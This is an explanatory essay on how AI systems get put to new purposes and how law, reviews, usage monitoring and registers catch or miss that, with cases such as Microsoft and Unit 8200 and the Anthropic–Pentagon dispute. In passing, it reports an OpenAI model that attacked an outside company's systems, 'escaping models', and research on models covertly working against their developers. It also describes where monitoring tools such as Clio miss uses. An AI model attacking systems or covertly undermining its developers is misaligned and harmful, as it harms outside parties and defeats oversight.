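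Suppose the council with the cameras is in the EU and all of these rules are in force. The supplier sells the network to find stolen cars by their number plates. That use is probably not high-risk, since a plate is not a feature of anyone's body and plate reading is not on the list. So nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment, and the duty to consider foreseeable misuse doesn't apply.

Next, the supplier adds software that lets detectives search for people by their clothing. This change would surprise residents the most, but it may not affect the system's legal status, because clothing is not biometric data. A lawyer could argue that following someone from camera to camera is profiling, which is on the list when police do it in criminal investigations, but the supplier's lawyers would probably disagree.

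The force's own technicians then take a general-purpose image model, which its developer sells for describing pictures, and set it up to match faces in stored footage with driving-licence photographs. The law now clearly applies, because a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The police would have to document the system, manage its risks and put it through a conformity assessment.

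They would need help from the model's developer. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) require the developer, as the original provider, to supply technical documents, explain known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms. A police force might then give up its plan or, if it is careless, go ahead without the documents it needs for a proper assessment.

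As a public body, the force would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system. It would describe how, how long and how often it meant to use the face matching, who would be affected, what could go wrong and how humans would supervise it. If any of this changed, the force would have to update the assessment. This requirement would be a good way to catch new purposes if the force didn't judge for itself whether anything had changed. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to their earlier data protection assessments instead of repeating them, which saves work but could carry an old description of the purpose into a new document.

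Finally, the chief starts using the approved face matching to record who attends demonstrations. The software is the same and was already high-risk. If the force described the software's intended purpose broadly, such as "identifying people in recorded footage for police investigations", it could argue that the purpose had not changed. The Act separately bars police from using this kind of face matching in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a real threat of one or a missing person. That rule is a greater obstacle, but an officer could still get round it by naming an offence such as blocking a road.

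The amendments include a ban that avoids some of these difficulties by treating providers and deployers separately. It concerns AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. The ban therefore still applies when a deployer finds this use for a product that the provider intended for something else. However, legislators could write it only because they already knew which purpose they wanted to ban.

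### Which duties apply now

Most of the legal rules in the camera network example do not yet apply. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the rule on repurposing and the fundamental rights assessment.

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public | 2 February 2025 |
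| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, including police work and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A deployer that moves a system into a listed high-risk use today therefore faces no penalty for skipping those duties, although it could still break one of the bans or data protection law. This part of the Act adds nothing to E in the adoption rule until December 2027.

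According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this rule to each type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. Systems for public authorities get only a limited grace period.

This test concerns the design, whereas a change of purpose can also count as a substantial modification. Suppose an employer has used an old system to rank job applicants and, in 2029, starts using it unchanged to choose whom to dismiss. Both uses are high-risk and the design is the same, so the employer could argue that the system is still exempt. A technical update that significantly altered the design would end the exemption, even if the employer's purpose stayed the same.

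### When is it still the same system?

Every rule about modification requires someone to judge whether a changed system is still the one that reviewers approved. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system for a month and adds fairness rules. The hospital's engineers also change it without the provider's oversight. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing important has changed, but many clinicians think it is now a different system.

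The paper proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its core function, must meet the same standards and meets them to the same overall degree. By that test, the hospital probably has a new system unless its provider planned for the changes, even though the system's purpose is still to sort patients.

According to the paper, a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT has a clear technical function, but its intended use is too vague to show when a modification has changed that use. Providers can exploit this vagueness to avoid a new assessment. The paper also describes listing every permissible change in advance as unrealistic.

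It recommends that providers describe purposes precisely enough to test, and list uses that don't comply. An auditor could find departures from "comparing number plates with a list of stolen vehicles" in a day, but "supporting public safety" is too vague to test. Suppliers and police forces both have reasons to prefer the vaguer wording, so precision will probably depend on a reviewer who refuses to approve it.

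### Data collected for one purpose

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has limited changes of purpose since 2018, and the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect it. Its purpose limitation rule requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Because the rule covers the data rather than the model, it still applies when a deployer replaces its software.

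To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to those people
- safeguards such as encryption

The EU Court of Justice's October 2022 decision in *Digi* shows how the test works. After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company, and the Hungarian data protection authority later fined Digi.

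The court held that a company may copy data for testing if this is compatible with the original purpose. It saw a real link here, because Digi had collected the data to provide a service and needed to fix errors to keep providing it, which would not surprise customers. But Digi broke a separate rule on storage by keeping the copy for longer than the tests required. Although the court left the final decision to the Hungarian judges, the testing itself was probably lawful.

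Buford's residency checks would probably do worse under this test if a European school ran them. Catching criminals has little connection with allocating school places, drivers would not expect the second use, and a child could lose a place as a result.

Purpose limitation restrains police and governments less than companies, because governments can pass laws that permit new uses. A separate EU directive lets police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. Detectives who moved from looking for stolen cars to looking for robbery suspects could often meet those conditions. The GDPR also lets governments authorise an otherwise incompatible use by law for reasons such as fighting crime, if the law is necessary and proportionate. In Singapore, which has different rules, the police obtained contact-tracing data through an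 older law of roughly this kind.

The organisation that wants the new use is also the first to apply the test, usually in private. A regulator may learn of the new use only after a complaint or, as with Digi, a security failure.

### Two ways to plan for change

Some reviewers accept that a system will change and try to plan for it. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

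For example, the plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that found 93% would fall outside the plan. So would a version that the manufacturer wanted to sell for finding tumours, because changes under the plan have to keep the device within its intended use. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and assessed from the start don't count as substantial modifications.

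Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reason to think this justification no longer holds. Possible triggers for a review include new tools or more computing power that make the model more capable, a serious incident, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

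The designs differ mainly in what happens after an unforeseen change. A manufacturer whose change falls outside its FDA plan may need a new application before it can sell the altered device. Under the EU code, people can usually keep using the model while its developer reassesses the risks. If a new use is discovered only at a six-monthly check, it will have been going on for three months on average, and for up to six.

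The code is better on paper at catching new purposes, because a change in use is itself a trigger. But its scope is much narrower, because the trigger matters only if the new use undermines the case that a very large risk is acceptable. For example, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control, and its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. If a police force started to identify demonstrators, none of those estimates would change.

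The FDA's change control plans have a different gap, because they bind only the manufacturer. US law generally leaves doctors free to use an approved device for another condition. A hospital could also start using a stroke-alert device to manage staff, by ranking its radiologists on how quickly they respond to the alerts. The change control plan would not apply, because the device itself would not have changed.

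### Models that stay inside the company

Reviews tied to public release can miss a developer's own use of a model before it is sold. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to appear inside AI companies first, and thought that some might only ever be used there. Writing in April 2025, they said that governance of such use appeared to be absent.

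Internal users may also have more freedom than customers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions of a model that lack its usual safeguards. Someone with that access could use the model for purposes that the customer version would refuse.

The law covers some internal use of AI models. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read as using "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring leading developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from their own use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The AI Act's preamble, however, suggests that a general-purpose model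 is not on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. A developer might try to argue that much of its automated research meets these conditions.

In November 2026 OpenAI set out a safety review that comes before internal use. Under *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in research, where staff train and test it in closed environments. It has to pass a safety review before it can move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before it can go to outside customers. Internal deployment greatly increases the model's access, since employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

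This closes part of the gap that Stix and colleagues described, since OpenAI now reviews models even if it never sells them. But the stated question at each stage is whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Suppose a manager at an AI company has an approved model that can read Slack to summarise engineering discussions, and then asks it which employees seem likely to complain to a regulator. The model's capability, access and stage have not changed, so that question gives the company no reason to review it again.

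OpenAI's new outside assessors are also not looking for changes in the company's purposes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations will work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That question is important, but it takes the developers' intentions as the standard, so a perfectly obedient model would still pass if OpenAI's managers changed what they wanted.

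Withdrawing an approval can be harder than giving one. Researchers from Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, according to Help Net Security, found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can end it. Someone inside the companies may well have that job, but an outsider who discovered a new use would not know whom to ask to reopen the approval.

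### Do reviewers reopen their decisions?

AI companies have revisited earlier decisions, but the clearest examples followed incidents or gains in capability. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model until it met stricter security controls, and found that the model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also began to revise its safety framework after another of its models had attacked an outside company's systems. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. These examples show that reviews at OpenAI can have consequences, but none of them began because someone had found a new purpose for a model.

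When new purposes were reviewed, outsiders or politicians had usually prompted the review. Lynnwood's police closed off their cameras after university researchers found immigration searches, and Singapore restricted police use of contact-tracing data after a question in parliament. Denmark's parliament reconsidered the DNA database only when burglary traces already dominated the unidentified profiles, and it then approved using the database for burglaries.

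Like the other known cases, these can't show how often deployers fail to reopen a review when they add a new use. An auditor could estimate this better by comparing a hundred impact assessments from three years ago with the deployers' recent records. Among deployers that had added a use, the auditor would calculate the share that updated their assessment before starting it.

One promising provision in the 2026 amendments to the AI Act applies when a company ends an investigation by making binding commitments. The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts behind its decision have materially changed, and a new purpose could count as such a change. But the office can use this power only after an investigation, and only for some systems, chiefly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms.

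### Which changes each tool can catch

| Tool | New means to an old purpose | New purpose | Changed objective | Change in who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Yes, if testers repeat it with the new tools | Only rules out what the system can't do | No | No |
| AI Act's rules on modification and repurposing | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, if the new use is high-risk | Only if it leads to a high-risk or banned use | Partly, since whoever repurposes a system can become its provider |
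| Fundamental rights assessment | If the deployer updates it | If the deployer updates it | Unlikely | If another body becomes the deployer and has to do its own |
| Purpose limitation | Rarely | Yes, for personal data, with wide exceptions for the state | Only if it leads to a new use of data | Often, when data passes to another organisation |
| FDA change control plan | Yes | If the manufacturer adds it, but not if a doctor or hospital does | No | No |
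| Review triggers in the EU code | Yes, if the model becomes more capable | Only if it affects a very large risk | No | Rarely |
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | If capability or access increases | Only if it requires a new stage or more access | No | Partly, when a model passes to a wider group of users |

A changed objective is hard to catch because these tools examine systems, data and uses rather than what the organisation is trying to achieve. The council that moved its speed cameras to collect more fines needed no new software or new kind of data. To catch the change, a reviewer would have had to compare the camera sites with the crash records and then ask the council why it was leaving dangerous junctions uncovered.

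## Can a change of purpose be detected while it happens?

A change of purpose can sometimes be detected while it happens, because a new purpose usually leaves traces, such as unfamiliar requests in a log or a jump in storage. But someone has to keep those records and check them. AI developers can see patterns across millions of users, but for privacy reasons they hide small groups from their own analysts. Governments publish lists of their AI systems only about once a year. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 after journalists found out what the unit was doing with them.

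### Summaries in place of transcripts

No team could read the millions of messages that people send to a chatbot each day, and few users would want it to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study conversations without people reading them.

Clio first uses a language model to answer a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out personal details. It then turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and sorts thousands of groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A final check removes any summary that still contains private information before analysts see the results.

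Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

The main advantage of this method is that analysts can find uses they hadn't thought of beforehand. For example, Anthropic's staff discovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

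The privacy rules also hide most of what a reviewer of one deployer would want to know. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a sample of a million, a purpose would then have to account for at least one conversation in 20,000 to appear. A cluster also needs enough separate accounts, so a purpose that only one police force had adopted would never appear, however often its officers pursued it. Clio's definition of private information includes facts that would identify a 15-person business, and the published results left out business customers.

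Sampling can also miss rare uses. Suppose a supplier examines one request in 1,000, and a police force runs 40 searches for protesters a month. Over a year, there is about a 38% chance that the sample includes at least one of those searches, and a single search would not form a cluster.

### Have existing users changed what they use AI for?

The best evidence that people's purposes in using AI have changed comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to the middle of 2025. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion a day.

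New users with different interests could have produced the same figures, so Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by sign-up date. Later groups sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within every group, and this accounted for most of the overall shift. It is still possible that few individuals changed how they used ChatGPT. If people who used it mainly at work moved to their employers' business accounts, which the study excluded, the non-work share among the remaining users would rise anyway.

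Each group also sent more messages per person over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to people slowly finding new uses for abilities the models already had. Their data generally can't separate the two causes, but a new capability fairly clearly increased the use of images. Requests to make or analyse images and other media rose from 2% of messages to just over 7%. They spiked in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained better image generation, and stayed well above the old level afterwards.

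Anthropic's figures show a similar shift with a different likely cause. For its March Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. Personal use of its chat service had risen from 35% to 42% since November. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If all other uses had kept the same proportions relative to one another, that fall alone would have raised personal use to about 38%. The arrival of many casual users probably explains much of the rest. Personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

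Anthropic compared different people in the same week, so its finding can't show that people turn to more serious work as they gain experience, which would be the opposite of what OpenAI found. The pattern could arise without anyone's purposes changing, because many early users were programmers and those who had found Claude useless for work may have left.

Sampling conversations on different days can create an apparent change in use. Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day for its June report, and found that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An analyst who compared a Wednesday with a Saturday would see a shift about twice as large as the one between November and February. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

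The June report also shows why purposes are becoming harder to read from transcripts. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, which gave the user many chances to mention what the piece was for. In Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out long tasks on a computer, the typical session that produced the same kind of writing contained one human instruction.

### What agents' records reveal

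Users of Claude Code hand over more decisions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have mostly changed how they supervised Claude rather than stopped supervising it.

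This is a change in who decides, and it could happen without a change in purpose. Better models were probably not the whole cause. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to over 45 minutes, but they lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Part of the change in approvals may come from people switching off a default setting. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to continue.

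Anthropic knows much less about the agents that other companies build on its models. It examined 998,481 individual actions by these agents, such as editing a file or sending a message, but had no reliable way to link separate requests into one piece of work. Suppose an employer has an agent that summarises staff surveys and starts using it to find likely union organisers. The agent would still open files, search them and write summaries, and each action on its own would look much as it did before.

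The shares of sales outreach and automated trading among the requests that companies' software sent to Claude at least doubled in three months, according to the March report. The increases could have come from existing customers adopting these purposes or from new customers, and the figures don't separate the two. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person, which is far too few to follow how one person's aims develop.

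A supplier could do better by comparing each large customer's requests with that customer's past requests. It might count how many of a police force's requests concern vehicles and how many concern people, and ask the force about any sudden change. The customer would have to agree to this, and the monitoring would expose the details that Clio was designed to hide.

Deployers hold fuller records of their own use, but their managers may not read them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to track the agents instead. A manager who relies on such a tool will notice a new use only if the tool's designer thought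 to display it.

### What public registers record

A public register lets outsiders see what a government says its systems are for. An executive order of December 2020 required most US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The combined list had about 700 entries for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024. The 2025 inventories, which agencies began publishing in January 2026, had more than 3,000 entries in all.

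The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that entries in 11 agencies' AI inventories nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Entries for generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting, because the GAO had earlier found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

Each inventory entry describes a system's intended purpose, so a reader could compare the wording from one year to the next. But the inventories are yearly snapshots and don't record a system's earlier purposes. An agency that finds a new purpose for a system might rewrite the old entry or list the new use under another name, and a reader could easily miss the connection.

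A new use of a system can be months old before it appears in a government register, as happened with the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave its officers the app in May 2025 so that they could identify people by pointing a phone at them. The app relied on a system that the government normally used to check travellers entering or leaving the country. 404 Media revealed the app that June. The Department of Homeland Security listed it in its inventory the following January, about eight months after officers had started using it and seven months after the press report. The listing added useful details, including the name of the supplier, the Japanese technology company NEC.

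Registers also leave out many of the systems that people worry about most. The US Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses of AI. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but entries for police, migration and border control go in a section that the public can't see.

Registers would show change much better if they kept a dated history of every entry and noted whenever an agency changed the stated purpose. They would still depend on the agency admitting that the purpose had changed.

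### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the part of the Israeli military that intercepts communications. In early 2025 The Guardian and other news organisations reported that the military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud services and AI during the war in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees protested, and the company ordered a review, partly by an outside firm.

Microsoft announced the result on 15 May. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and Microsoft said they had found no evidence so far that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices.

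On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. They reported that the unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and that the system had been running since 2022. By July 2025 Azure held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, most of it in the Netherlands. Some of the intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets.

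Microsoft replied that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store, and that its work with the unit was meant to strengthen cybersecurity. Unit 8200 had listened to Palestinians' calls long before this, but according to the journalists' sources, the military's own servers didn't have enough space to keep the calls of a whole population. The shift from surveillance of selected people to surveillance of nearly everyone seems to have depended in large part on cheap storage, which is not itself an AI capability.

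Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical advisers. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence to support parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, because Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article.

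Smith said that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and had not opened the customer's files. Such records can show how much storage a customer buys, where it is and which AI services go with it, but not whether the files are phone calls or payroll records, or whose voices are on them. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

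The biggest difference between the two reviews was probably that the second had a specific allegation to check. A storage bill can help show whether a military unit is keeping a huge archive in the Netherlands, but it is hard to tell from a company's accounts whether its technology has harmed anyone in Gaza. Lack of access doesn't fully explain why the first review missed this, because the second didn't open the customer's files either, and much of the evidence it used presumably existed in May. Some of the journalists' documents and sources came from inside Microsoft, so at least a few employees knew part of the story.

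According to the journalists, the system ran for about three years before the public heard of it, and Microsoft then took 50 days to act. Outsiders were therefore decisive, but only because people with inside knowledge were willing to talk to them.

### Where suppliers can't look

Microsoft at least had bills to examine. Other arrangements leave the supplier with even less.

| Where the system runs | What the supplier can usually see | Who else might notice a new purpose |
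|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat service | The text of requests, mostly through automated summaries | The user's colleagues or family |
| A supplier's cloud, for a business or government | The services and storage it sells; contents only if the contract allows it | The deployer's staff and auditors |
| The deployer's own machines | Almost nothing after delivery | The deployer's staff, and the people affected |
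| A classified network | Only what staff with security clearance may see and report | Official inspectors, some legislators, leakers |

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download them. A police force that runs such a model on its own computers sends nothing back to the developer. This can be the best choice for privacy, because witness statements stay on the force's computers. But it also means no outside company can notice when detectives start giving the model lists of demonstrators.

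Classified networks combine that isolation with legal secrecy. In May 2024 Microsoft said that it had put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on a network cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Tools like Clio can't be used to monitor such a network from outside. An agency could run such a tool itself, but it would then be checking its own purposes.

Researchers who study intelligence agencies have only fragmentary evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, relies on leaked documents, official statements and vaguely worded requests to suppliers. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data. The AI can probably map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. Almost all of this happens in secret. The group studied the UK most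 closely and found that the government exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. The group suspects, but doesn't show, that most other countries do the same.

The group's evidence supports its claim about secrecy much better than any claim about what the agencies want. Outsiders would have roughly the same limited information whether a spy agency used AI only for the purposes that ministers approved or had added ten others. Inspectors with security clearance can examine more, but the public usually has to take their word for what they found.

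### Monitoring tools can change purpose too

Detecting a change of purpose requires records, which someone may later use for a new purpose too. Flock's search logs helped journalists discover searches made for immigration enforcement, but a police chief could use the same logs to find out which officers had been investigating a friend.

Clio could become a surveillance tool with very little change. Its analysts choose the question the model answers about each conversation. They could replace a question about the user's task with one about the user's political opinions, and the rest of the system would work as before. Dropping small clusters would still protect individuals to some extent, but it would not protect a large political or religious group. Tamkin and colleagues discuss the danger of someone misusing systems like theirs, and *CLIOPATRA* addresses the separate danger that private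 details can leak through the summaries.

The Microsoft case involves the same conflict. To find the phone recordings on its own, the company might have had to search its customers' files, including those of hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties. A company that routinely searched those files would catch more misuse, but it would also hold a power over its customers that governments would soon want to use.

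China has built an identification system for AI agents, and its designers discuss this risk openly. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes how the system lets investigators trace an agent to its owner while hiding the owner from the businesses the agent deals with. Employees of two of the bodies that run the system co-wrote the paper, and its public opening was planned for the third quarter of 2026. Joining is voluntary under current law.

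A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number but no name, and the Center links the number to the person's agents. When a service asks an agent for proof, the agent shows that it belongs to a verified person without revealing who, and the service keeps a record. Neither the ministry nor the Center can identify the owner alone, so a legal authority has to make the Center hand over the number and then make the ministry match it to a name.

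He and colleagues acknowledge that both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel either of them, and that no technical barrier would stop an improper request. They also warn of function creep. Officials might at first trace agents only for serious crimes, then extend this to minor administrative offences, private lawsuits or routine surveillance, which could turn the system into a continuous record of what citizens' software does.

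To guard against this, they propose an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews of who may trace agents and why, expiry dates for those permissions, and public statistics. None of these is part of the system they describe.

Oversight would be awkward to arrange. Each body can log its own half of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the two logs, because anyone who did could also identify people. An inspector with both logs could detect function creep, but would also hold the power that the designers split between two bodies to prevent abuse. One proposal is to let an oversight body demand and compare the logs under strict legal limits, though its proponents accept that full auditing and full privacy partly conflict.

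Statistics would be easier to publish but hard to interpret. If officials reported no traces in the first year, the system might have deterred misuse, been too new to attract any, or had hardly anyone join. A rising number would be just as ambiguous unless officials also published the reason for each trace.

An expiry date works even if nobody detects a change of purpose, because officials who want to keep their tracing powers have to explain what they have been using them for. Without one, a citizen who suspects that officials have extended those powers has to find evidence and then persuade someone to stop them.

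## Can a deployer be held to its original purpose?

To hold a deployer to its original purpose, someone must be able to see what it is doing and ensure that a breach would leave it worse off. People have tried contracts, company charters, ethics boards, local laws and rules trained into AI models. Each has restrained someone for a while, but those restrained, or their suppliers, could often loosen the limits themselves.

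The best-documented recent test is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to rule out two specific uses of its models and put both in writing before the military had adopted either.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side contested. The usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous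 warfare.

These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once Anthropic had supplied a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Software in Claude Gov scored how risky each prompt looked, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

For well over a year the Pentagon treated none of this as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained by suing the government. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and later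 amendments added work whose description the government blacked out. The companies also promised to brief the Pentagon on likely future uses of AI, so they were helping to shape what it would want next.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

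From December to March, Dario Amodei argued over the wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei justified one exception by saying that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and the other by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control. The second reason is an engineering judgement, which a developer knows a great deal about, but the first is about what the law ought to be, and a developer has no special authority on that. After a court released the emails, Constantin (2026) concluded in an article about them, *Anthropic*, that the real argument was over who decides how the military uses advanced AI.

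### An ultimatum and two lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in California, later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

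Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

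Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed about the outcome.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
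| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

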